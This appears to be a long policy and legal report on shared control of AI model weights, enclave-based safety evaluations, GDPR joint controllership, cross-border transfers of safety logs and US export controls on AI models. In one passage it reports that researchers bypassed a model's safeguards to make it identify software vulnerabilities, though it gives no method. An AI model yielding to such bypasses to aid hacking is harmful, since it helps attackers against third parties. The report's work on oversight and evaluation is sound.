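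The weights can be changed so that the model's answers stay the same but a piece of the model from last week no longer fits a piece from today. Doing this every 30 seconds increased delays by 3%. An attacker who joined mismatched pieces needed at least 60% as much training text as someone starting from scratch. These tests used small models, with at most about a billion weights.

Secret sharing protects the weights better, because a share reveals nothing by itself. In Shamir's method, which *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) summarises, the secret is the point where a curve starts, and each party receives a different point on the curve. Under a two-of-three rule, the curve is a straight line. Suppose one of the model's weights is 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 5, and counts modulo 11, which means that numbers return to 0 after 10:

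share of party x = 7 + 5x (mod 11)

The three parties receive 1, 6 and 0. Any two of them can draw the line and find the weight, 7. One party alone learns nothing about the weight, because every possible value from 0 to 10 fits its share equally well, given the right slope.

The parties can also calculate directly on their shares, so that the complete model never exists. This is called secure multiparty computation, and it is very slow for language models. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a system in which three parties needed about five minutes per token to run a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. The two-server method in *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) is 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than the best earlier system of its kind, but by default it protects only the user's input and treats the weights as public.

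Encrypting the weights and splitting only the key among the parties is much more practical. An enclave loads the model once enough parties have released their shares of the key, and runs it at nearly normal speed. But the complete model exists inside the enclave, so the parties have to trust the hardware.

Some researchers want governments to hold such keys. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so nobody can deploy the model until an oversight body grants a key. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares a related scheme to the locks on nuclear weapons that several people must open together. These ideas are at an early stage. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has prototyped a system that requires several parties to approve a training run, and it is unclear what should happen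 if one of them does not respond.

### Tests that neither side fully sees

Shared control has advanced furthest in safety testing. An evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them might train on them, even by accident. The developer wants to keep its weights secret. If each loads its material into an enclave, neither has to trust the other with that material.

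In July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* called shared governance through enclaves hypothetical. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic published that November. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The evaluator wrote its code using fake versions of both, and the enclave ran the code only after both sides had approved it. The whole process took 28 minutes. Computation took only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

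Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets in August 2026. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report that two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The procedure was meant to work as follows:

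1. One party rents the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties check the signed hash of the enclave's software.
3. Each uploads its secret material and its code. It may black out parts of the code, provided that these parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Both review the code and approve it.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they have chosen.

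The pilot fell short of this in ways that favoured Google. Gemini relies on proprietary code that the team could not replace in time, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. Google's service verified the enclave's signature, and outsiders could not check parts of the operating system by rebuilding them. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. The pilot is therefore good evidence that such tests are feasible, but weaker evidence that an evaluator that distrusts the developer could rely on one.

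These tests raise few data protection problems, because the evaluators don't need to use prompts from real users. The main obstacle is that developers can refuse to take part. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Joint controllers under Article 26

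Under Article 26 of the GDPR, two or more parties are joint controllers if they together determine why and how to process personal data. They must agree who performs which duties and tell the people whose data they process the essence of that agreement. Those people can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever the agreement provides. Organisations can become joint controllers through what they do, even without a formal agreement.

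The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted the concept broadly, mainly in cases about advertising:

- *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) concerned a German training company with a Facebook page. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors and gave the company only anonymous statistics. The company was still a joint controller, because it had made the collection possible by opening the page and had influenced it by choosing criteria for the statistics. The Court added that joint responsibility need not be equal.
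- *Fashion ID* (2019) concerned a clothing shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they did not click it. The shop was jointly responsible for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.
- *IAB Europe* (2024) concerned an advertising association that had written rules for recording whether web users consent to tracking. SCL's *CJEU issues ruling in IAB Europe referral about auctioning of personal data* explains that the association appeared to influence how its members processed these records. It did not matter that the association had no access to the data. The Court did not automatically hold it responsible for the advertising that followed, and in 2025 a Brussels court found that it was not.

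The members of a group that trains a model on personal data and writes common rules for its use would very probably be joint controllers of that processing, even if each member stores only meaningless numbers. But if one member uses the model to screen job applicants, the others are probably not responsible for that use, as long as they had no say in it.

### A two-of-three model and a demand for erasure

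Suppose a hospital in Lyon, a university in Leiden and a research institute in Munich train a medical model together. Each stores one share of the weights, and any two can load the model into an enclave to run or change it. A former patient discovers that the model can reproduce his name and diagnosis, and he writes to the Munich institute to demand erasure. Assume he has a right to erasure and no research exception applies.

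#### Who must answer?

Munich must answer the patient, normally within a month, even if the partners' agreement names Lyon as the contact for patients. It may ask Lyon to do the work, but it cannot require the patient to contact Lyon instead.

*Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Scheibner, Raisaro and colleagues, 2020) suggests that an institution without the data should refer a request to the one that has them. That would work for the patient's original file, which is in Lyon, but not for the weights, because no single institution has them.

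#### Can Munich comply alone?

If Munich deletes its share, the other two can still run the model, so the patient gains nothing. In general, if any k of n holders can run a model, destroying it requires n − k + 1 of them to delete their shares:

| Rule | Holders needed to run or change the model | Holders needed to destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
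| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |

Munich therefore needs one partner's help. Together they could retrain the model without the patient's data or use an unlearning method, then issue new shares. At least two holders must also delete their old shares and any backups, or someone could restore the old model.

A filter that blocks answers about the patient would take less work. The enclave could prevent the model from running without the filter, and two institutions would have to act together to remove it. The partners could therefore argue more convincingly than the developer of a downloadable model that their model passes the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity. They would still have to show that the filter withstands attacks.

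If both partners refuse to help, Munich should stop taking part, record its objection and tell the patient that he can complain to a data protection authority, which could order all three to act. The patient could also sue for damages under Article 82, which requires each controller responsible for the harm to compensate him in full. A controller that pays can then recover the others' shares. Munich avoids liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible", which would be difficult if it had joined a scheme with no procedure for erasure.

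#### Is one share personal data?

Mathematically, a single Shamir share contains no information about the patient, and some legal support exists for treating it as anonymous. In 2015 Estonia's data protection authority considered a study that used secure multiparty computation to link 10 million tax records with 600,000 education records. According to the *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023), the authority found that the study processed no personal data, and a later EU-funded project concluded that this would still hold under the GDPR. Scheibner and colleagues argue that fragments are not personal data if each institution can only access the data it physically holds.

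The argument is weaker for the three institutions. It was made for studies in which the parties wanted a statistical result and had no reason to reassemble anyone's records, whereas the institutions are supposed to combine their shares to run the model. According to the ICLR case report, the association in *IAB Europe* could identify people using information that its members had to give it. If Munich's contract entitles it to call on a partner's share, and the two can then get the diagnosis out of the model, the share is probably personal data for Munich, though probably not for a thief who stole only that share.

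It is harder to argue that the parts are anonymous when a model is split by layers. The layers contain real weights, and the 40% figure suggests that one part of a network can preserve much of what the whole has learned.

Munich would gain little even by proving that its share is anonymous. It helps decide how the group trains and uses the model, so it can be a joint controller of that processing without holding any personal data.

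### Evaluators who ask for usage logs

To find out how often people get around a model's safeguards, an evaluator needs real conversations, or at least statistics about them, because invented prompts cannot show what real users do.

If the provider gives the evaluator a copy of its logs, the evaluator normally becomes a controller of that copy and takes on all of a controller's duties. Under the SRB ruling, the provider must already have told users about such recipients.

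It would be safer to run the evaluator's code where the logs are held than to send the logs to the evaluator. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers studied the French video platform Dailymotion. The researchers wrote their code using invented data. Dailymotion reviewed the code, ran it on the real data and returned the results, which showed that its algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. Beers and Toner propose using the same method on a chatbot's user logs, for example to measure how often it gives toxic answers.

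An evaluator that never sees users' conversations may still be a joint controller. Like the company in *Wirtschaftsakademie*, it chooses what to measure and receives only statistics. Under *Fashion ID*, its responsibility would cover the analysis it requested, but not the provider's collection of the logs or the provider's other uses of them. An evaluator could avoid joint controllership by working as the provider's processor, but then the provider would decide what to study and the test would not be independent.

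Public authorities in the EU, including government evaluators, cannot use legitimate interests as their legal basis for processing personal data when they perform their tasks, so they need a law that gives them the task. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission obtain access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but does not mention users' conversations. An agency that wants conversation logs should therefore ask for statistics first, and for individual conversations only under a law that clearly covers them.

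#### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU and measures against them. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

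| | Voluntary access to an AI provider's logs | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | The provider | A national regulator |
| Lawful basis for the company | Usually legitimate interests | Legal obligation |
| Who checks the researchers | The provider | The regulator |
| Permitted purpose | Whatever the contract allows | Systemic risks in the EU |

Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated. A chatbot's search function might qualify as a search engine, but that probably would not give researchers access to users' other conversations. Those conversations are also more private than most posts on platforms. A similar law for AI providers should therefore give researchers statistics by default and require strong reasons for anything more. Its main benefit would be to stop providers from vetoing research that might embarrass them. Beers and Toner point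 out that the owner could refuse any question in OpenMined's projects, and suggest legislation as a backstop.

### What the contract must settle

Article 26 requires joint controllers to divide their duties under the GDPR, but a shared model needs more detailed rules. The partners should agree on:

- which uses of the model they decide on together, and which each partner decides on alone
- who answers requests from individuals, and by when
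- when a partner must release its share, for example to carry out an erasure
- who may combine shares, and where, with a ban on doing so outside the enclave
- what happens if a partner goes bankrupt, stops responding or receives a court order for its share
- how they replace old shares and prove that they have deleted them
- who keeps the usage logs, for how long, and who may read them
- who reports a breach to the authority, which normally has to happen within 72 hours
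- how they divide the cost of damages

The ban on combining shares also needs technical safeguards. *Secure multiparty computation (SMPC)*, guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, warns of collusion between parties, especially if several use the same infrastructure. Three institutions that rent servers from one cloud company may be less independent than their contract suggests. The guidance recommends access controls, audit logs and a strong contract.

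An evaluator's contract should also cover what it may publish, and what it does if its results reveal a serious crime.

### Does joint liability deter partners?

A cautious lawyer might advise a university not to hold a key to someone else's model, because the university could owe full compensation for harm that a much larger partner mostly caused. Never having seen the data would not be a defence. If the larger partner went bankrupt, the university could not recover the money. LexBlog's *EU Court of Justice confirms earlier case law on broad interpretation* (2024) suggests that *IAB Europe* could affect organisations well outside advertising.

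On a more favourable reading, Article 26 already provides a legal form for shared control, so the partners do not have to found a company or wait for a special statute. They need a written agreement about who does what, which any sensible group would want anyway. People harmed by the model can complain to any of the partners.

The favourable reading is more convincing for partners that build and run a model together. Each would be a controller if it worked alone, so joint control adds fairly little risk, and *Fashion ID* limits their responsibility to the stages they influence. However, Article 26 only organises duties about personal data, so the partners have to write their own rules on who may stop a dangerous model.

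The deterrent is more serious for an outsider that holds a key only as a safeguard, such as a charity that can help block a model's release, because it gets no revenue from the model to pay damages with. Under the Board's guidelines, one sign of joint control is that the processing would be impossible without each party's participation. This is a problem for a charity whose consent is needed every time the model runs. The charity would be safer if it voted only on releasing the weights or changing the safeguards, and had no say over users' data. It might still want to read usage logs before deciding how to vote, and would then be responsible for that use of them.

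## Transfers and exports: logs, models and users across borders

A provider's reviewers, customers and partners are often in different countries, so it also has to comply with data transfer rules and export controls.

### When reading a log is a transfer

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a transfer takes place if three conditions hold:

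- The GDPR applies to the exporter's processing.
- The exporter sends the data to another controller or processor, or makes the data available to it.
- The recipient is in a country outside the area.

Remote access counts as making data available. Suppose a US company serves its European users through an Irish subsidiary, which keeps its logs in Dublin. When the parent's safety team reads those logs from California, the subsidiary has made a transfer, even if nobody copies a file. Under the guidelines, a user who types a prompt directly into a service run from California does not make a transfer, because the user is neither a controller nor a processor. There is also no transfer if an employee of the subsidiary opens the logs on a business trip.

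The simplest of the three main ways to make a transfer lawful is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. The UK and Japan have such decisions. Without one, the exporter and recipient can sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses, which bind the recipient to European rules. The exporter must then assess whether the recipient's government could override the contract, for example through surveillance laws. If it could, the exporter must add protection such as encryption, or stop the transfer.

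Article 49 also permits some transfers without either safeguard, including those necessary for a legal claim or to protect the life of someone who cannot consent. The Board reads these exceptions narrowly, so they might cover a transfer in a single emergency, but not daily transfers to a team that reads flagged conversations.

The provider needs the contract and the assessment to use a contractor in Manila, because the Philippines has no adequacy decision. It could avoid both by hiring reviewers in Dublin, but would then need enough European staff to cover nights and specialist subjects such as virology.

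### The EU-US framework after Latombe

The Court of Justice struck down two earlier EU-US arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. The current one, the Data Privacy Framework, is an adequacy decision from July 2023. It covers only US companies that certify they follow its rules.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's decision approving the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court, the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, is not independent, and that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. It found that the US government can remove the review court's judges only for cause, and that review after collection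 is enough.

The General Court considered the facts as they stood in July 2023. It therefore did not assess the January 2025 removal of the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left the board without a quorum. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. The appeal does not suspend the framework, so a certified provider can keep relying on it.

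Many companies sign standard clauses as a backup. These would help if a company lost its certification, but might not help much if the Court of Justice annulled the framework because of American surveillance law, since the same law would count against the clauses too. A provider that wants to continue its safety monitoring after such a ruling needs to be able to run it from Europe.

### TikTok and DeepSeek

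In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok 530 million euros, 485 million for unlawfully transferring European users' data to China and 45 million for failing to tell users about the transfers properly. TikTok had told the regulator that it stored the data in the United States and Singapore and that staff in China accessed it remotely. The regulator treated this access as a transfer. TikTok's assessment had identified Chinese laws on terrorism and espionage that differed substantially from EU standards, but the company had not shown that European users' data was protected against them.

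TikTok also told the regulator in April 2025 that it had found some European data on servers in China after all. The regulator gave it six months to comply or suspend the transfers, and TikTok appealed.

An AI company that lets engineers in China debug a misuse classifier using European conversations would face the same questions. Without an adequacy decision for China, it would have to show that Chinese authorities could not obtain the data, which is difficult if the engineers need to read the conversations. Under the four grades, reviewing European logs is "allowed on conditions" from California and at best "allowed but costly" from China.

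In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, found that DeepSeek was unlawfully passing German users' data to processors in China. DeepSeek had ignored a request to fix this or withdraw its apps, so Kamp reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. DeepSeek had no office in the EU and therefore no lead regulator, so each national authority could act alone.

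These actions concerned DeepSeek's own app. A European company can still download the weights of a DeepSeek model and run it on a server in Frankfurt, without sending anything to China. That solves the transfer problem, but DeepSeek then cannot monitor the model for misuse, and the company running it may not do so either.

### American and Chinese limits on outbound data

The United States also restricts some outbound data. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited deals that give "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. The rule also covers deals with companies these countries own, people who mainly live there and certain employees.

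Data counts as "bulk" if, over 12 months, it covers more than 100 people for genomes, 1,000 for biometric identifiers, 10,000 for health or financial data, or 100,000 for linked identifiers such as an email address with an IP address. A large provider's safety log easily exceeds the threshold for linked identifiers. The rule applies even to anonymised and encrypted data, so removing names does not exempt a log. It prohibits providers from selling or licensing bulk data to a covered company. They may hire a covered contractor or employee who can see the data only if they meet government security requirements.

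China restricts exports of personal data under its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, but relaxed the rules in March 2024. In general, a company may now export non-sensitive data about fewer than 100,000 people a year without special formalities. It needs a certificate or a standard contract filed with the authorities for up to a million people, and a government security assessment for more than that. Sensitive data require a contract or certificate even for one person, and an assessment for 10,000 or more. Companies also need government approval before they give personal data stored in China to a foreign court or police force.

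#### Comparing logs after an attack

Suppose hackers use an American model to write malware and a Chinese one to write phishing emails. The models' developers have found 40 suspicious accounts, some of them French, and want to compare their logs.

The American developer could probably send details of the 40 American accounts, because that number is far below every threshold, though repeated exchanges might add up to one. The Justice Department's rule also targets commercial deals, so an unpaid exchange may fall outside it. The Chinese developer could send account names without special formalities, but sending conversations that mention someone's health or bank account would require a contract or certificate. If it knew the FBI would receive the data, it would be wise to seek government approval first.

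The French accounts are the hardest to share, because sending them to China raises the problem TikTok could not solve. The developers would do better to exchange the malware's fingerprint, the wording of the phishing emails and the times of the attacks, and each investigate their own users.

#### Checking compliance with a treaty

Governments might agree to limit the training of dangerous models and send inspectors to check compliance. Privacy law would hardly affect checks based on chip counts, electricity use and total computation, because these are not personal data. China might still treat some of these figures as "important data", which need a security assessment before they leave the country.

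Data transfer rules could restrict inspectors' access to usage logs, which they might want in order to confirm that a developer had withdrawn a banned model. A treaty could address this in its text, because the Justice Department's rule exempts transactions under certain international agreements, and the GDPR accepts a binding agreement between public authorities as a safeguard. A voluntary deal between companies would not qualify for either provision. Inspectors could also avoid most of the problem by running their code where the logs are stored and taking away only totals. If they needed to see model weights or chip designs, however, export controls could apply.

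### Chips, weights and cloud access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American goods, software and technology need an export licence, based on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what. An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China. This "deemed export" rule is based on the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and does not apply to people with US green cards or asylum.

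In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. It also created a category for the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and replaced it piece by piece:

- In January 2026 it set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. According to the Federal Register, shipments there may not exceed half of US shipments, and buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.
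- On 31 May 2026 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for such chips even in an office elsewhere.
- On 19 November 2026 a new rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the category for weights. Morrison Foerster explain that it also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

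Weights therefore no longer have their own category, but a developer may still need a licence to send them to a blacklisted company or for military use.

#### Is cloud access an export?

A customer in Shanghai who rents a chip in Malaysia never receives the chip. American law has therefore generally not treated cloud access as an export, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), though it may be one if the customer can obtain controlled technology through the connection. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014.

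In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) argued against banning cloud access for whole countries, because a cloud company can cut off a dangerous customer at any time, which a chip seller can't do after the sale. They proposed denying large amounts of computing power only to blacklisted organisations. To catch customers who split a job among several cloud companies, they suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two companies which customers they share without revealing the rest. This would make comparing customer lists less intrusive, although the matches could still be personal data.

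In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS a broader power to regulate remote access directly (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). The Senate had not yet voted on the bill in July.

The November rule regulates the chips instead of the connection, which avoids the question. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk future restrictions.

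### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

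The order depended on nationality rather than location, at least as Anthropic described it. Checking users' IP addresses would therefore not have been enough:

| User | Did the order cover them? | Result of blocking foreign IP addresses |
|---|---|---|
| French citizen in Lyon | Yes | Correctly blocked |
| French citizen on a work visa in San Francisco | Yes | Wrongly admitted |
| US citizen in Lyon | Apparently not | Wrongly blocked |
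| US citizen in San Francisco | No | Correctly admitted |

It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, some of whom may have been needed to repair the safeguards. On 26 June a second letter exempted those employees and a list of trusted organisations and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos. By then Anthropic had been working on a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing its evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)), and access returned on 1 July.

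#### Was it lawful?

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS's regulations also let it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

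The second ground fits badly because those regulations concern particular countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that such letters usually concern specific customers and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

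A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Users receive answers, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. This looks like the cloud access that BIS had long said it did not control. Mayer Brown adds that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS could already control such access. That argument is good but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a disputed power. The government could also argue that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. That argument would justify blocking those answers much more readily than blocking all of the model's output.

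No court decided the issue. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but it dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

#### A licence in all but name

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has nevertheless created such a requirement. He cites OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the Anthropic order. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants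 Congress to require disclosure and court review.

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler gave this argument some support in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told Congress that the letter had not needed review by other departments, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

The government finalised the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without seeing the rules, providers do not know whether the next order will depend on their users' citizenship, residence or employer, so they cannot tell which of this personal data they need to collect.

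### Asking users for their nationality

After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they need controls to assess users' nationality. Most of the rules in this area do not require that:

| Rule | Fact that matters | Whom the company has to check |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR transfer rules | Where the recipient of the data is | Its staff, contractors and partners |
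| US bulk-data rule | Where the recipient lives, or who owns or employs them | Its staff, contractors, partners and investors |
| Deemed-export rule | Citizenship or permanent residence | People who receive controlled technology |
| November 2026 chip rule | Where the customer company and its parent have their headquarters | Large business customers |
| June 2026 order | Whether the user is a foreign national | Everyone who uses the model |

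Only the June order would have made a consumer service check the nationality of ordinary users.

#### What the GDPR allows

Nationality, unlike ethnicity, is ordinary personal data. The American order, like the 2024 proposal for identity checks on cloud customers, could not provide a lawful basis in Europe, so the provider would have to rely on legitimate interests.

An order that excludes fewer people can require the provider to collect far more data. If an order excludes all foreigners, only people who claim to be American have to prove it, and the provider can refuse everyone else without asking for proof. If an order excluded only Chinese citizens, every user in France would have to prove that they were not Chinese citizens.

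In both cases, a yes or no from a digital identity wallet would be enough. Collecting everyone's nationality now, in case a future order requires it, would be hard to reconcile with data minimisation. A provider could instead build the check in advance and switch it on only for a restricted model.

#### Discrimination law

Even if a company can lawfully ask customers their nationality, it can still break the law by acting on the answer. The EU's 2018 regulation on geo-blocking bars traders from refusing many online services to EU customers because of their nationality or place of residence. It makes an exception if EU law or a member state's law requires the refusal, but not if American law does. A provider that sold a model to Americans living in Lyon but refused French customers there could well breach this regulation. Withdrawing the model from the whole EU would carry less legal risk,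 though it would also exclude Americans the order did not cover.

California's Unruh Act forbids businesses to discriminate by citizenship or national origin. A company that follows a federal order has a strong defence, but only for what the order requires, so a provider that refused US citizens because they were born in China would not be covered.

In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company's export checks had placed unnecessary demands on non-citizen workers. General Motors had combined those checks with the separate process of verifying that new employees may work in the United States. An AI developer should check nationality only for staff who need controlled technology, and keep the answers out of hiring decisions.

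#### What the provider ought to know

A company's obligations under export law also depend on what it knows about a customer's purpose. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company can be liable if it deliberately avoids finding out. BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that reaches them in the normal course of business.

If a provider adopts encrypted inference to protect hospitals, its staff never see the prompts in the normal course of business, so it has not obviously blinded itself. Its position would be much worse if its classifier flagged signs of military work by one customer and it then moved that customer to an encrypted service. A provider can reduce the risk by checking who its business customers are before encryption hides what they do.

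### The exception for encrypted data

Export law makes one large concession to encryption. Under 15 CFR 734.18(a)(5), sending, taking or storing technology or software abroad is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it.
- The encryption meets a US government standard or is equally effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

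"End-to-end" means that the data stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt them. Each side may handle the data unencrypted inside its own secure network, but that network must be within one country. An American developer can therefore back up encrypted weights on a French cloud service without exporting them, as long as it keeps the key to itself.

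Suppose an American chip designer wants an AI model running in an enclave in Dublin to check controlled design files. The enclave has to decrypt the files to work on them. The designer could argue that this meets the purpose of the exception, because the key never leaves the enclave's chip and no foreigner can read the files. The files also stay encrypted from sender to recipient if the enclave itself counts as the intended recipient.

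The wording makes this argument risky. The exception covers sending, taking and storing, but does not mention processing. The designer is the final recipient of the answer, and before it arrives the files are readable in Ireland, on a machine that someone else operates. BIS does not appear to have published guidance on enclaves, so a cautious company would assume that the exception does not apply and check whether the files need a licence for Ireland.

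An enclave in the United States would be simpler. Nothing would leave the country, and the encryption would help show that the server's foreign administrators had not received the files. Homomorphic encryption fits the exception better than a foreign enclave does, because the files would never be readable abroad, but it is still far too slow for this work.

The GDPR treats encryption less generously. Sending encrypted personal data abroad normally still counts as a transfer, but encryption can make the transfer lawful. In recommendations first issued in 2020, the European Data Protection Board accepted encrypted storage in countries with excessive surveillance if the keys stay in Europe or another place with adequate protection. It also accepted splitting data among processors in different countries, as in secure multiparty computation, if no government could reassemble the pieces. It could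 not find an effective technical safeguard for a cloud company that needs to read the data in such a country. An enclave falls between these cases. The company's staff cannot read the data, but its machine decrypts them, and the local government might be able to order the company or the chip maker to remove that protection.

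## Security duties and regulators' powers: data protection law used as safety law

Data protection law mostly puts conditions on safety controls, but it also makes some of them compulsory. Under the GDPR, a company must assess serious risks before processing personal data, keep the data secure, report breaches within 72 hours and stop processing if an authority orders it to. Regulators have used these rules on ChatGPT, Grok and other AI services. The rules work much less well for autonomous agents, because an agent can break into a computer system without touching personal data.

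### Risk assessment before launch

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The controller has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. EU guidelines list nine criteria for high risk, including scoring people, handling sensitive data, operating on a large scale and using new technology. Processing that meets two of them usually requires an assessment. A general-purpose chatbot meets at least three, as does a classifier that scores users for misuse, so an AI company has to assess its safety controls as well as its product.

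If a high risk remains that the company cannot reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to respond, and can take six more in complex cases. This consultation is the closest the GDPR comes to a licence for AI, but it is easy to avoid because the company writes the assessment itself and can conclude that the remaining risk is low.

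A missing impact assessment can still delay a launch. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU release of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not received one. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later, with clearer information and more controls for users.

Article 35 covers only risks that come from processing personal data, so a company that tests an agent's hacking skills on invented targets may not need an impact assessment, however dangerous the agent is.

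### Security measures and employees' use of AI

Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to test regularly whether their security measures work. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove that its security was adequate, which is difficult without records of the tests.

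Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, reports in *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) that public bodies and companies had notified it of many breaches in which employees put citizens' personal data into public AI tools. Most of these organisations had internal rules against this and had told their staff about them. The authority concludes that rules alone are often not enough. It wants organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical measures where possible, and to check that these work, for example through logs of employees' AI use and spot checks.

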